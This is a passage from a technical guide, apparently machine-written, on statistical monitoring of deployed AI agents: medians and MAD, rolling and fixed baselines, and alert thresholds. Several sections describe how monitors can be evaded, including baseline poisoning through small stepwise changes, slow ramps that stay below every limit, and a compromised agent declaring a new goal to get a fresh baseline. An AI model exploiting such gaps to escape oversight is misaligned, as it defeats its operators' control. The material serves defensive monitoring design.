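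The MAD of a small count is coarse even when it isn't zero. If the MAD of tool calls goes from 1 to 2, the score of a session with nine more calls than the median drops from 6.1 to 3.0, crossing the limit of 3.5. Handling time in seconds doesn't have this problem.

### Skewed measurements

Durations, token counts and costs have a long upper tail, because a session can take twenty times as long as usual but its duration can't fall below zero. The MAD combines distances above and below the median into a single number, so it understates the spread above the median and overstates the spread below it.

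Suppose the median handling time is 40 seconds and the logarithms of the times follow a normal curve, with about two-thirds of sessions between 18 and 89 seconds. The MAD is then about 20 seconds, and a robust z-score of 3.5 corresponds to 40 + 3.5 × 1.4826 × 20 = 144 seconds. About 5.5% of ordinary sessions take longer than that. The lower limit is −64 seconds, so the monitor could never flag a session as too fast, even if the agent skipped all its checks and answered in one second.

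Taking logarithms first solves the problem in this example, because the logarithms are normally distributed. Another method is to calculate separate MADs for the sessions above and below the median, which here are 29 and 17 seconds respectively.

| Method | Flags sessions above | Ordinary sessions above that limit | Flags sessions below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MAD, in seconds | 144 seconds | 5.5% | None |
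| Separate upper and lower MADs | 188 seconds | 2.6% | None |
| One MAD, on logarithms | 658 seconds | 0.02% | 2.4 seconds |

Separate MADs only halve the false labels, but they don't require the logarithms to be normally distributed. Mandal proposes log(1 + value) for an agent monitor, since some sessions use no tools and the logarithm of zero is undefined. In his example, a nightly batch job inflates the mean and spread until nothing looks unusual.

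Taking logarithms makes the score less sensitive to long sessions, so a session must run for eleven minutes, over sixteen times the median, before its score reaches 3.5. This is a reasonable threshold for statistical outliers, but a shop may also want to be alerted to a five-minute session because a customer was waiting, and it can set a fixed time limit for that.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin warn that many apparent outliers arise only because the analyst assumed the wrong distribution. When 5% of sessions score above 3.5 day after day, the operator should therefore check the shape of the data before looking for faults in the agent.

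### A median between two kinds of task

A change in the task mix can move the median further than the mean, as happened with the January refunds. The effect is largest when two kinds of task are about equally common. If order-status questions take about 20 seconds (standard deviation 4) and refunds take about 90 seconds (standard deviation 15), hardly any session takes between 35 and 50 seconds.

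If the share of sessions that are status questions falls from 52% to 48%, the median moves from near the top of the status group, at 27 seconds, to near the bottom of the refund group, at 63 seconds. The median more than doubles, while the mean rises only from 53.6 to 56.4 seconds.

Chance alone can produce this jump. If the true share of status questions is 50%, the share among 400 sessions has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so it will exceed 52% on about one day in five and fall below 48% about as often. The formula for the median's standard error also gives a very large value here, because f is close to zero in the gap between the groups.

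Calculating a separate median and MAD for each type of task solves this problem. The medians would stay near 20 and 90 seconds whatever the mix of tasks. An operator who wants a single figure can then average the medians with fixed weights, such as each task's share last quarter.

Splitting sessions by type makes each median less precise. If 400 sessions divide evenly into eight types, each median is computed from 50 sessions and its standard error is 2.8 times as large. It usually makes sense to separate the few types that differ greatly in length and leave similar ones together.

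### Rare extreme sessions

The main objection to the median and MAD is that they barely respond to a few extreme sessions, which are often the ones an operator most needs to know about. Hampel had in mind errors such as misplaced decimal points and copying mistakes, where the extreme value is false and the analyst wants to limit its effect. But the session with 90 tool calls really took place, and the shop paid for every call. If an agent starts getting stuck in loops in one session out of 25, the median and MAD will barely change, so they are poor at detecting the problem.

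Suppose an agent handles 400 sessions a day, the measurement is normally distributed across sessions, and 4% of sessions (16 of them) become extreme while the rest stay the same.

1. The middle of all 400 sessions now lies at the 52nd percentile of the ordinary ones, since 0.5/0.96 = 0.521.
2. On a normal curve this is 0.05 standard deviations above the old median. The median's standard error is 0.063, so the move is within its noise. The MAD grows by about 5%, which is within its noise too.
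3. About 4 sessions a day used to exceed the old 99th percentile. Now about 20 do, so the share has gone from 1% to 5%.
4. The standard error of a 1% share in 400 sessions is √(0.01 × 0.99/400), or 0.5 percentage points. The share has therefore risen by eight standard errors.

For counts this small, "eight standard errors" somewhat overstates the evidence. But if the expected count is 4 sessions, the chance of seeing 20 or more is still only about one in 100 million.

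For the median to move by three standard errors, about 13% of the sessions, or 52 a day, would have to become extreme. The share above the old 99th percentile moves by three standard errors after about 6. For a small change that affects every session, however, the median is the better measure:

| Change in 400 sessions | Movement of the median | Movement of the share above the old 99th percentile |
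|---|---|---|
| 4% become extreme | 0.8 standard errors | 8 standard errors |
| All rise by 0.2 standard deviations | 3.2 standard errors | 1.4 standard errors |

These figures treat the old median and the old 99th percentile as exactly known.

The mean might also have caught both changes. If the 16 extreme sessions lie ten standard deviations above the others, the mean rises by 0.4 standard deviations, which is eight times its standard error. But one session at 160 standard deviations would raise the mean by the same amount. The share of sessions above a fixed line distinguishes the two cases, because 16 extreme sessions raise it by four percentage points, while one session raises it by a quarter of a point, however extreme it is.

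For budgets, though, the mean is the right figure, because total spending is the mean cost per session multiplied by the number of sessions. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the mean cost was about sixteen times the median, so a forecast based on the median would have predicted only about a sixteenth of the actual spending. Hampel accepts this kind of exception, giving the example of average income, where a few very high values are real and count towards the result. He advises great care with the tail of the distribution.

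Robust summaries of agent behaviour therefore need a tail measure beside them. Mandal's design records the 95th and 99th percentiles as well as the median and MAD, though his published tests do not show how much these percentiles add. The share of sessions above a fixed threshold is often easier to use than a daily percentile. The 99th percentile of 400 sessions depends on the highest four or five values and varies a good deal, whereas a simple formula gives the noise in a share. The threshold should be set using data from a longer period. In 12,000 sessions, about 120 lie above the 99th percentile, so chance variation makes the true share above the threshold uncertain by only about a tenth of its value.

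The daily percentage of sessions above a threshold does not measure severity, because a session just above the threshold counts as much as one ten times higher. A single disastrous session also hardly changes the percentage. A robust z-score for each session can reveal such a session, because it compares the session with ordinary ones and has no upper limit.

Someone should also read the flagged sessions, because whatever caused them may also affect sessions that look normal. Iglewicz and Hoaglin illustrate this with twenty invented measurements. One of them, 17.64, is obviously wrong because the rest lie between 7 and 8. An investigation then finds that an incorrectly set instrument produced that value and three others that had looked fine. Similarly, a fault in the refund tool might cause 90 calls in one session and a single unnecessary retry in dozens of others.

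## Comparing the last 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days

The 24-hour window gives the earliest warning of a change, but it holds the fewest sessions, so its median is the noisiest. The 7-day window includes each day of the week once, which evens out the difference between weekdays and weekends, and it shows whether a change has lasted more than a day. The 30-day window has the steadiest median and represents the agent's recent normal behaviour.

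Comparing a recent window with an older one is a standard technique, which *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) traces to work by Kifer and colleagues in 2004. Choosing the window length is hard. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) says that a short window may lead to false positives and a long one to false negatives. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), short windows work better for sudden changes but might miss gradual ones. Using 24-hour, 7-day and 30-day windows together avoids having to pick one length.

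In the simplest version the windows are nested, so a session from this morning counts towards all three medians.

### How the medians respond to a step

If an update makes nearly every new session's value higher than nearly every old one's, a window's median stays near the old level until new sessions are the majority, then jumps to the new level. With even traffic, the jump comes when half the window lies after the update, which takes about 12 hours for the 24-hour window, 3.5 days for the 7-day window and 15 days for the 30-day window.

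Say refunds take the support agent 40 seconds, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds and a bell-shaped distribution, and an update raises the typical time to 60 seconds:

| Time since the update | 24-hour median | 7-day median | 30-day median | Gap, 24 hours against 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 41.7 | 40.2 | 40.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 day | 60.0 | 40.8 | 40.2 | 19.8 |
| 3 days | 60.0 | 44.6 | 40.6 | 19.4 |
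| 7 days | 60.0 | 60.0 | 41.6 | 18.4 |
| 14 days | 60.0 | 60.0 | 46.1 | 13.9 |
| 16 days | 60.0 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 6.1 |
| 30 days | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 |

For example, after 7 days, new sessions make up 23% of the 30-day window (7/30), and all of them have higher values than the old ones. The 30-day median is therefore at the 65th percentile of the old sessions (0.5/0.77), which is 0.39 standard deviations above 40 seconds, or 41.6 seconds.

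The gap between the 24-hour and 30-day medians shrinks to almost nothing after about two weeks, although refunds still take 20 seconds longer than they used to. An operator who returned after a month away and checked only that day's gaps would conclude that nothing had changed.

When a step is small compared with the normal spread of sessions, the old and new values overlap, and the median moves roughly in proportion to the share of new sessions. It has still moved halfway after half the window, but the gap between the 24-hour and 30-day medians starts to shrink at once. If the step has size d, that gap is about d × (1 − t/30) after t days. For a step 20% larger than the alert limit, the gap would therefore exceed the limit for only about five days.

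These times assume steady traffic. The median depends on sessions rather than hours, so if the shop's traffic triples on the day of the update and stays there, new sessions become the majority in the 30-day window after 7.5 days instead of 15.

### How the medians respond to a ramp

*Tutorial on running median subtraction filter* (2024), written for astronomers who search for brief signals, proves that a window's median equals the value at its midpoint if the series has no noise and only ever rises or only ever falls, as in a step or a ramp. A rolling window ends now, so its midpoint lies half a window in the past. The medians of the 24-hour, 7-day and 30-day windows therefore describe the agent as it was 12 hours, 3.5 days and 15 days ago.

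1. Let the typical value of a measurement rise by r per day.
2. The 24-hour median lies 0.5r below the current level, the 7-day median 3.5r below it and the 30-day median 15r below it. Noise that is symmetric around the typical value doesn't change this.
3. The gaps are therefore 3r for 24 hours against 7 days, 11.5r for 7 days against 30 days, and 14.5r for 24 hours against 30 days.

Once the ramp has lasted 30 days, these gaps stop growing, so they measure how fast the agent is changing but not how far it has moved. If r is 0.02 standard deviations per day, the gaps stay at 0.06, 0.23 and 0.29 standard deviations. After 90 days the agent's behaviour has moved by 1.8 standard deviations, but the largest gap is still 0.29.

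Any alert limit therefore leaves some ramps undetected forever. Chance variation aside, a ramp slower than c/14.5 per day will never push any gap past a limit of c. For a limit of half a standard deviation, that is 0.034 standard deviations per day, or about one a month. A lower limit would detect slower ramps, but noise in the window medians restricts how low it can be set.

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) give an example in which the mean of a measurement climbs from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. When they split the period into two halves, the averages differ by only 5, because each half mixes earlier and later values. They conclude that what looks like drift depends on where the analyst places the windows as well as on the process being measured.

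Another way to detect a ramp is to estimate its slope. *Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers* (2012) notes that ordinary median filters remove outliers and preserve sudden shifts but do not properly represent linear trends. It cites the repeated median as a method designed for trends. The repeated median calculates the slope from each point to every other point, takes the median slope for each point, and then takes the median of those medians. Applied to 90 daily medians, this method would estimate r directly, and a few bad days would hardly affect the estimate.

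Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, distinguish incremental drift, in which the data change smoothly, from gradual drift, in which old and new behaviour occur side by side for a time. A staged rollout causes gradual drift. In the refund example, the 24-hour median would be only 42.3 seconds when the new version handled 30% of sessions, but 56.1 seconds when it handled 60%. The share of sessions over 50 seconds would rise in step with the rollout, so it would reveal the change much earlier than the median.

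### Why rolling windows need a fixed reference

Comparing each new 24-hour median with a fixed reference shows how far the agent has moved in total. For the ramp above, the gap is r × (t − 0.5) after t days. It passes 0.5 standard deviations after 25.5 days and reaches 1.8 standard deviations after 90 days. For the refund step, the gap stays at 20 seconds as long as refunds take 60 seconds.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) uses both rolling and fixed references on e-commerce data. In one dataset, it compares each window with the period just before it. In another, it compares every new batch with the same reference set from before the drift, which also reduces computation a good deal. The two methods are complementary for monitoring an agent, because rolling windows indicate roughly when a change began and whether it is continuing, while a fixed reference detects changes that are too slow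 or too old for rolling windows to detect.

The table assumes a large upward change and even traffic. A plus sign means the more recent window has the higher median, a minus sign means it has the lower one, and 0 means the gap is within normal noise. A downward change reverses the signs.

| What happened | 24 hours against 7 days | 7 days against 30 days | 24 hours against 30 days | 24 hours against fixed reference |
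|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step, 12 hours to 3.5 days ago | + | 0 | + | + |
| Step, 3.5 to 15 days ago | 0 | + | + | + |
| Step, over 15 days ago | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| Ramp, for over 30 days | + (3r) | + (11.5r) | + (14.5r) | + and growing |
| Episode of under 3.5 days, in progress | + | 0 | + | + |
| The same episode, a day after it ended | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery, 12 hours to 3.5 days ago | − | 0 | − | 0 |
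| Recovery, 3.5 to 15 days ago | 0 | − | − | 0 |

A brief episode looks the same as a new step while it lasts. For example, if the order database is slow for two days, the 24-hour median rises and falls again, but the slow sessions never make up more than 2/7 of the 7-day window. To tell the two apart, the operator has to wait to see whether the 7-day median shifts, or find the cause.

"Recovery" in the table means the agent returns to its old behaviour after more than 15 days at the higher level. The rolling windows then show the same pattern as a new downward step, so the monitor may raise a second alert just when someone has fixed the fault. The fixed reference distinguishes recovery from a new step because its gap returns to zero when the agent recovers.

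Smaller changes produce less distinct patterns. Five days after a small step, all three rolling gaps are positive, much as they are during a ramp. The two can be told apart over the next few weeks, because the gaps shrink after a step but stay the same during a ramp.

### Leaving out the period under test

Comparing nested windows understates a recent change because the baseline includes the sessions being tested. The last 7 days contain 23% of the sessions from the last 30. If the measured value rises by a small amount d in every session from those 7 days, the 30-day median rises by about 0.23d, leaving a gap of about 0.77d. Comparing the last 7 days with the 23 days before them gives the full d.

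The 24-hour window makes up only 3% of the 30-day window, so leaving it out makes little difference there. On a ramp, the gaps are:

| Comparison | Nested | Period under test left out |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours against 7 days | 3r | 3.5r |
| 24 hours against 30 days | 14.5r | 15r |
| 7 days against 30 days | 11.5r | 15r |

By the same figures, when 7 days are compared with 30 days, a large step remains visible for 11.5 days with nested windows and 15 days with separate ones. Separate windows are therefore better for that comparison, and they require no extra computation.

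Researchers who want to detect a change usually separate the windows. *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (2024), for example, defines the problem as comparing the newest part of a window with the rest of it. *You Are Not My Teammate* (Lee and Kim, 2026) used both separate and nested windows to look for signs that someone other than the owner was playing a League of Legends account. To detect a change, it compared an account's last 5 matches with the 20 matches before those. To check that a player's style is stable, it compared the last 30 matches with the last 35, and found that they were much closer to each other than one player's matches were to another's. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because 30 of the 35 matches were the same.

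### What published designs recommend

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a framework for security monitoring of agents. The framework requires every implementation to keep two baselines and measure deviations from both. The short-term baseline is a rolling window that allows near-real-time scoring. Its recommended length is 24 hours, compared with 90 days for the long-term baseline.

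Sharif proposes the long baseline to counter baseline poisoning, in which an attacker changes an agent's behaviour in steps too small to trigger an alert. The rolling baseline shifts with the behaviour, so later misuse looks normal. The proposal treats a large difference between the two baselines as a warning sign.

Sharif calls the 90-day baseline a "reference window" but doesn't say whether it rolls. If it does, its median lags by 45 days and the gap to the 24-hour median is 44.5r, or 0.89 standard deviations at a drift of 0.02 per day. That is three times the gap that a 30-day window gives, but it is also constant, so an attacker could stay below any limit by moving more slowly, which only a frozen baseline would prevent.

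The framework also compares each agent with other agents in the same role. This can reveal that one agent has drifted from the others, even if it did so slowly. It would not detect a model update that shifts the whole group at once.

AEBA is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that expires after six months. Sharif's April 2026 version contained the same two baselines and was due to expire on 17 October. Sharif replaced it on 26 August with a second version that is valid until 27 February 2027. The IETF lists the April version as an individual draft with no publication stream, so AEBA is one company's proposal and not a standard.

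AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data before turning on anomaly detection, because detectors with too little history raise false alarms and people then lose confidence in the whole system (*AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*). It then advises rolling the baseline forward, with weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer windows for stable agents. A baseline frozen at launch would eventually flag every day as abnormal, because an agent's normal behaviour legitimately changes.

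That is a fair objection to a fixed reference that triggers alerts every day and never changes. It is less of a problem if the operator reviews the gap weekly or monthly and replaces the reference after approving a change. Rolling baselines alone have the opposite weakness, because a tool that adapts to a slow trend will not reliably report it. AWS recommends its CloudWatch anomaly detection for catching gradual drift that static limits miss, but a post on the AWS Cloud Operations Blog presents the tool's ability to adapt to slow, long-term trends without anyone adjusting the alarm as an advantage.

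Sharif and AWS give plausible reasons for the lengths they recommend, and those reasons are consistent with the arithmetic above. But neither reports testing the lengths, so their documents don't show whether 90 days works better than 60, or four weeks better than six.

### Weekday cycles and seasons

Customers often behave differently at weekends. Gower-Winter and colleagues classify this regular alternation as recurring drift, but for an agent's operator it is part of normal variation. Suppose refunds take 40 seconds on weekdays and 46 at weekends, when fewer staff are available to approve them. The 7-day median is then about 41.5 seconds. The 24-hour median is 4.5 seconds above the 7-day median on a Sunday evening and 1.5 seconds below it on a Wednesday, although nothing has changed from one week to the next.

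Comparing each Sunday with the previous four Sundays removes the weekly cycle, but the baseline then holds four days of sessions instead of 30, so its median is noisier. Another method is to subtract the usual difference for each day of the week before comparing. This keeps all the data but works only if those differences are stable.

The comparison between 7 and 30 days has a smaller version of the same problem. Thirty days is four weeks and two days, so the window has ten weekend days when it ends on a Sunday and eight when it ends on a Friday, while a 28-day window always has eight.

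Longer cycles are harder to handle. AWS's *CloudWatch Anomaly Detection* describes a model that learns hourly, daily and weekly patterns from up to two weeks of data, which includes each weekday at most twice and is too short to show yearly patterns. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends a baseline that covers busy periods, quiet periods and seasonal variation, but two to four weeks of data cannot cover a year's seasons. Until an agent has run for a year, its operator has to judge seasonal alerts by other means, such as checking whether the gap disappears when the figures are split by type of task.

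### New agents

The rolling comparisons are not meaningful when an agent is first deployed. During its first week, the 7-day and 30-day windows contain the same sessions, so the gap between them is zero whatever the agent does. A dashboard should mark a window as incomplete until the agent has been running for the window's full length, so that readers don't mistake the zero for evidence of stability.

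Borrowing another agent's baseline works only if the two do similar work. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* points out that coding agents and agents that answer questions from documents have very different normal patterns, so applying the same limits to every agent produces false alarms or misses real problems. A shop that launches its support agent in a second country could reasonably start with the first country's figures. If no similar agent exists, the operator can use sessions from realistic pre-launch tests as a temporary reference, then replace them with live data after two to four weeks.

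A reference frozen right after launch may also be unrepresentative, because in the first weeks customers may ask odd questions out of curiosity and staff may correct the prompt several times. Freezing the first period in which nobody changed the agent would avoid some of this.

### Baselines tied to the agent's goal

An agent that switches from answering order questions to processing refunds will use different tools, and with a single baseline the switch would look like drift. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that keeps a separate baseline for each of an agent's goals. Each baseline records how often the agent takes each kind of action, which tools it uses and typical features of its action sequences. The framework compares recent behaviour with the baseline for the current goal, so a change in behaviour counts as suspicious when the goal has stayed the same.

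The comparison uses Jensen-Shannon divergence for categories such as tools, and the Mann-Whitney U test for amounts such as response times. The Mann-Whitney U test ranks all the values from both periods together and checks whether one period's values tend to rank higher. Because it uses only ranks, the test limits the influence of extreme values, as the median does, so a ten-hour session has no more influence than any other session at the top of the list.

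Identifying the agent's goal is difficult. If the agent declares its own goal, a compromised agent could declare a new one and receive a fresh baseline. Wang and colleagues therefore adopt a new baseline only when the declared change agrees with the agent's behaviour and the outside context, and they continue to watch for manipulation. A customer-support company can more easily assign each session a task type based on the customer's request instead of asking the agent.

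New goals, like new agents, have no history. The framework starts with a baseline from a similar goal if one exists. Otherwise, it sets cautious limits and refines them as data accumulate, with general anomaly detection as a fallback.

Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 scenarios. Language models generated the scenarios and judged the results. The figure is for the whole framework, so it doesn't show how much the goal-based baselines contribute. It also doesn't show how they would perform on months of real sessions.

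### Starting again after an approved change

When a company deliberately changes its agent, the old baseline no longer describes normal behaviour. Suppose the shop approves a prompt that makes the agent check the policy twice, adding one tool call to every refund. The rolling windows will show a gap for about two weeks and the fixed reference will show one permanently. The shop could handle this as follows:

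1. Log the date of the change and the expected effect, here one extra call per refund.
2. Check that the effect matches. If refunds suddenly need three extra calls, something else has changed too.
3. Start the rolling windows again from that date, so that they do not mix old and new sessions.
4. Freeze a new reference after at least two full weeks, and keep the old one.

The log also helps separate approved changes from unexplained ones. Sharif requires signed records of deployments, and an abrupt shift without one counts as a warning sign. This works only for changes the company makes itself, since a vendor's silent update leaves no record in the log.

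A new baseline should exclude unusual periods. *What time period does AWS anomaly detection train on?*, a page on AWS's question-and-answer site, quotes the user guide's advice to exclude outages, deployments and holidays from the training data. If a deployment has a lasting effect on the agent's behaviour, the baseline should also exclude all data from before the deployment, because it reflects the agent's old behaviour.

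Old references are worth keeping because a series of small approved changes can add up to a large one. If the shop approves ten changes in a year and each adds 0.2 standard deviations to the handling time, the total is 2 standard deviations, but the agent looks normal again each time the reference is replaced. Comparing the current median with the first reference shows the full difference, so someone can decide whether it is acceptable.

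### Choosing window lengths from data

The lengths of 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days follow the calendar, and a different agent may need different ones. Lee and Kim chose the length of their baseline from data. They considered windows of 5, 10, 20, 25 and 30 matches and gave each length two scores:

- Stability is high if a player's profile hardly changes when the window grows to the next larger size.
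- Sensitivity is high if the profile differs clearly from the profile over 35 matches, so that short-term behaviour remains visible.

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Lee and Kim combined them by comparing each window length's distance from the ideal, 1 on both scores, with its distance from the worst case, 0 on both. The 20-match window did best, with a combined score of 0.558. A score of 0.5 is halfway between the worst case and the ideal, so the 20-match window was a compromise, only slightly closer to the ideal. They set the recent window to 5 matches because they expected fewer to give unstable results.

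To test the method, Lee and Kim asked ten account owners to change their style deliberately for at least five matches. It flagged eight of the ten. At the same limit, it also flagged 15 of 100 ordinary accounts, and nobody knows how many of those had really changed hands. Lee and Kim acknowledge that lasting misuse gradually becomes part of a rolling baseline, so their method suits only short or occasional misuse.

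An agent's operator can improve on this procedure by choosing the window length that best detects changes. They could, for instance, take three quiet months from the logs, calculate how much consecutive windows of each length differ, and add a known shift to the later sessions. The best length reveals the smallest important shift soonest, at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

For an agent with little traffic, each window can contain a fixed number of sessions, as in the game study, rather than cover a fixed time. Every median then has about the same precision, but the period it covers varies. Quality scores from human reviewers may need such windows even when traffic is high. The interviewing agent that Zhang and Esposito followed had only 14 batches of scored production interviews in five months, one to two weeks apart, so a 24-hour window would have been empty on most days.

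ADWIN, a widely used drift detector, adjusts the window length automatically. It keeps a growing window and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. When the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part. This removes the need to choose a length in advance, but a few extreme sessions can distort the averages. Because ADWIN discards the older data after each detection, it also needs a fixed reference as much as the rolling windows do.

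Gower-Winter and colleagues are sceptical of all such methods. They think an alert shows at best that the chosen windows look different, and that it is often infeasible to verify that the underlying process has changed. This criticism is strongest for anonymous data streams, whose source nobody can inspect. A company that runs an agent can investigate an alert in its own logs and replay old tasks. This can settle many alerts, but not all of them, particularly when the vendor controls the model.

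## Setting and tuning alert thresholds

Whether a gap between two windows looks alarming depends on what one divides it by. Suppose the support agent's median session usually costs 11.0 cents and today's median is 12.6. The rise of 1.6 cents can get two very different scores:

- Dividing by the scatter of individual sessions, which have a MAD of 3 cents, gives 1.6/(1.4826 × 3) = 0.36.
- Dividing by the scatter of past daily medians, which have a MAD of 0.3 cents, gives 1.6/(1.4826 × 0.3) = 3.6.

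The score of 0.36 means that the cost of a typical session has risen by about a third of the normal difference between sessions, so today's costs still largely overlap with last month's. But the daily median is rarely as far from 11.0 cents as the score of 3.6 indicates, so something has probably changed.

The customary limit of 3.5 makes sense only for a score that measures how surprising a change is. If it were applied to a score that measures the size of the change, it would trigger no alert until the median session cost reached 26.6 cents.

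An alert should require a change to be both large and surprising. A very busy agent's daily medians might have a MAD of only 0.02 cents, so a rise of a tenth of a cent would score 3.4 for surprise, but nobody would act on it. For an agent with a few sessions a day, the MAD of the daily medians might be 2 cents. A rise of 3 cents is large but would score only 1.0 for surprise, because rises of that size are common for that agent. The size limit can be set in ordinary units, such as 10% of the usual cost, which makes it easier to agree on with whoever pays the bill.

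The longer windows work the same way. The gap between the 7-day and 30-day medians should be divided by the past scatter of that same gap.

### Noise in a daily median

For normally distributed data, the standard error of the median is about 1.25 standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of sessions. Three standard errors are therefore 0.19 standard deviations (3 × 1.25/√400) for an agent with 400 sessions a day, and 1.25 standard deviations (3 × 1.25/√9) for an agent with nine.

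These are the smallest shifts an operator can expect to see at a limit of three standard errors. They cross the limit on only about half of all days, because noise is as likely to pull the median down as up. A shift has to be four standard errors to cross the limit on 84% of days.

The formula is also optimistic, because it includes only the luck of which sessions happen to arrive. Real days differ in other ways. A supplier may send out a faulty batch on Tuesday, or the order database may be slow on Thursday. The cost example shows how much this matters:

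1. The past daily medians have a standard deviation of 1.4826 × 0.3 = 0.445 cents.
2. Sessions have a standard deviation of 1.4826 × 3 = 4.45 cents, so the formula predicts a standard error of 0.279 cents for 400 sessions.
3. Variances add, so real differences between days account for √(0.445² − 0.279²) = 0.347 cents.

The smallest detectable shift is therefore 1.33 cents, rather than the 0.84 cents the formula gives. More traffic would hardly help, because 40,000 sessions a day would reduce the scatter of the daily medians only from 0.445 to 0.348 cents.

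*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) recommends running an agent repeatedly on one task while the model version, configuration, tools and starting memory stay fixed. This gives a useful measure of the agent's own randomness. But customers and databases also vary when the agent is in service, so an alert limit based only on these runs would be too tight.

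The denominator is also an estimate. A MAD calculated from 30 daily medians is typically off by about 20%. If it is 20% too low, a limit of 3 is effectively 2.4, and false alarms are six times as common. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, discusses the same problem in factories and presents a remedy by Gandy and Kvaløy. They resample the baseline many times and widen the limit until the false-alarm rate has a 90% chance of meeting its target. In the chapter's example, which has 100 baseline measurements, the limit widens from 2.94 to 3.38 standard deviations, and real changes take only slightly longer to detect.

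### Counting false alarms

A company that runs 3 window comparisons on each of 20 measurements for 200 agents makes 200 × 20 × 3 = 12,000 checks a day. On a normal curve, 0.27% of values lie more than 3 standard deviations from the centre and 0.047% lie more than 3.5 away. A threshold of 3 would therefore produce about 32 false alarms a day, and a threshold of 3.5 about 6.

These counts depend heavily on the tails of the noise. The right-hand column uses a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a standard curve that looks much like the normal one but produces extreme values more often:

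| Limit | False alarms a day, normal noise | False alarms a day, heavier tails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 278 |
| 3.5 | 6 | 156 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 92 |

Raising the limit from 3 to 4 removes nearly all false alarms when the noise is normally distributed, but only two-thirds of them when the noise has heavier tails. An operator therefore has to count false alarms in real data.

The counts are also averages, and false alarms tend to come in clusters because cost, tokens and duration usually rise together. Two of the three comparisons also use the same 24-hour median, and many agents may share a model or a database. So the company might get no alerts for a week and then eighty in one morning. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a drift monitor for clinical risk models in 48 simulated runs. At the middle of three limits, the monitor raised 27 false alarms, all in five runs.

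Overlapping windows also make false alarms cluster. Today's 7-day window shares six of its seven days with yesterday's, so the two medians are far from independent. If the 7-day median exceeds a limit of 3 by chance today, the probability that it will exceed it again tomorrow is about 36%, compared with 0.1% if the two values were independent. An alarm that lasts three days is therefore weak confirmation of drift.

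When there are too many false alarms, engineers start to ignore the alerts or switch them off, which Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, describes as alarm fatigue. They may also respond to noise by changing the system. The quality-control pioneer W. Edwards Deming called this "tampering" and argued that it makes a process more variable. For example, engineers might add a line to an agent's prompt after every bad day, and each new line might cause real drift.

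### Reducing false alarms, and the cost in delay

A persistence rule raises an alert only when a gap exceeds the limit several times in a row. Rath's Agent Stability Index, for example, requires three consecutive windows. If p is the chance of exceeding the limit on any one day and days are independent, a rule that requires two days in a row raises its first alert after (1 + p)/p² days on average.

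Suppose the daily median shifts by 2 of its own standard deviations. A limit of 3 standard deviations detects this after 6 days on average, but requiring two days in a row above the limit increases the delay to 46 days. It also reduces false alarms from a single check from about one a year to about one in 750 years. That is far stricter than necessary, so the operator can lower the limit. Requiring two days in a row beyond 1.8 standard deviations, in the same direction, gives a false alarm about every 400 days and detects the same shift after 4.7 days on average.

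At a similar false-alarm rate, a persistence rule with a lower limit detects small lasting shifts faster. It detects large ones slightly more slowly and cannot raise an alert on the first day. A separate, much higher limit for single days would cover emergencies. For 7-day windows, the repeated checks should be a week apart so that they share no days.

Another remedy is to raise the limit as the number of checks grows. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of checks. For a 5% chance per day over 12,000 checks, the limit becomes 4.6. Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it at every batch size, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helps.

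Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, the average share of alerts that are false:

1. Convert each score into a p-value, the chance of a score at least that extreme when nothing has changed.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable false discovery rate q, and find the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k × q/12,000.
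4. Raise alerts for the k smallest p-values.

With q at 10%, an isolated change needs a p-value below 0.1/12,000, or a score of about 4.5. If a vendor's update shifts so many measurements that 120 alerts qualify, the cut-off is 120 × 0.1/12,000 = 0.001, or a score of 3.3. The procedure therefore detects widespread changes faster than isolated ones. A lone shift of 3.5 standard deviations would take about 6 days to detect, compared with 1.4 days at a limit of 3.

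The guarantee holds when the checks are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. It also requires accurate p-values, but 90 days of one measurement provide no direct evidence about events that happen once in 120,000 checks. To estimate p-values that small, the operator has to assume the scores follow a normal curve or pool the scores of many agents.

**Alerts should open and close at different levels.** Suppose the alert limit is 3.5 and a real change produces an average score of exactly 3.5. With normal noise, the score is above the limit on only half of all days, so the alert keeps opening and closing. If the alert opens at 3.5 but closes only below 2, noise would close it on just 7% of days, although some alerts would stay open a little longer after the agent has recovered. The closing test should use the fixed reference, because the gap from a rolling reference shrinks by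 itself even if the change persists.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) uses two levels of response to drift. When an agent's drift score exceeds the limit, a person reviews a sample of its recent reasoning. The agent goes out of service only if the score exceeds 1.5 times the limit or stays high for too long. This is sensible because a false alarm then usually means an hour of reading instead of an interruption to the service.

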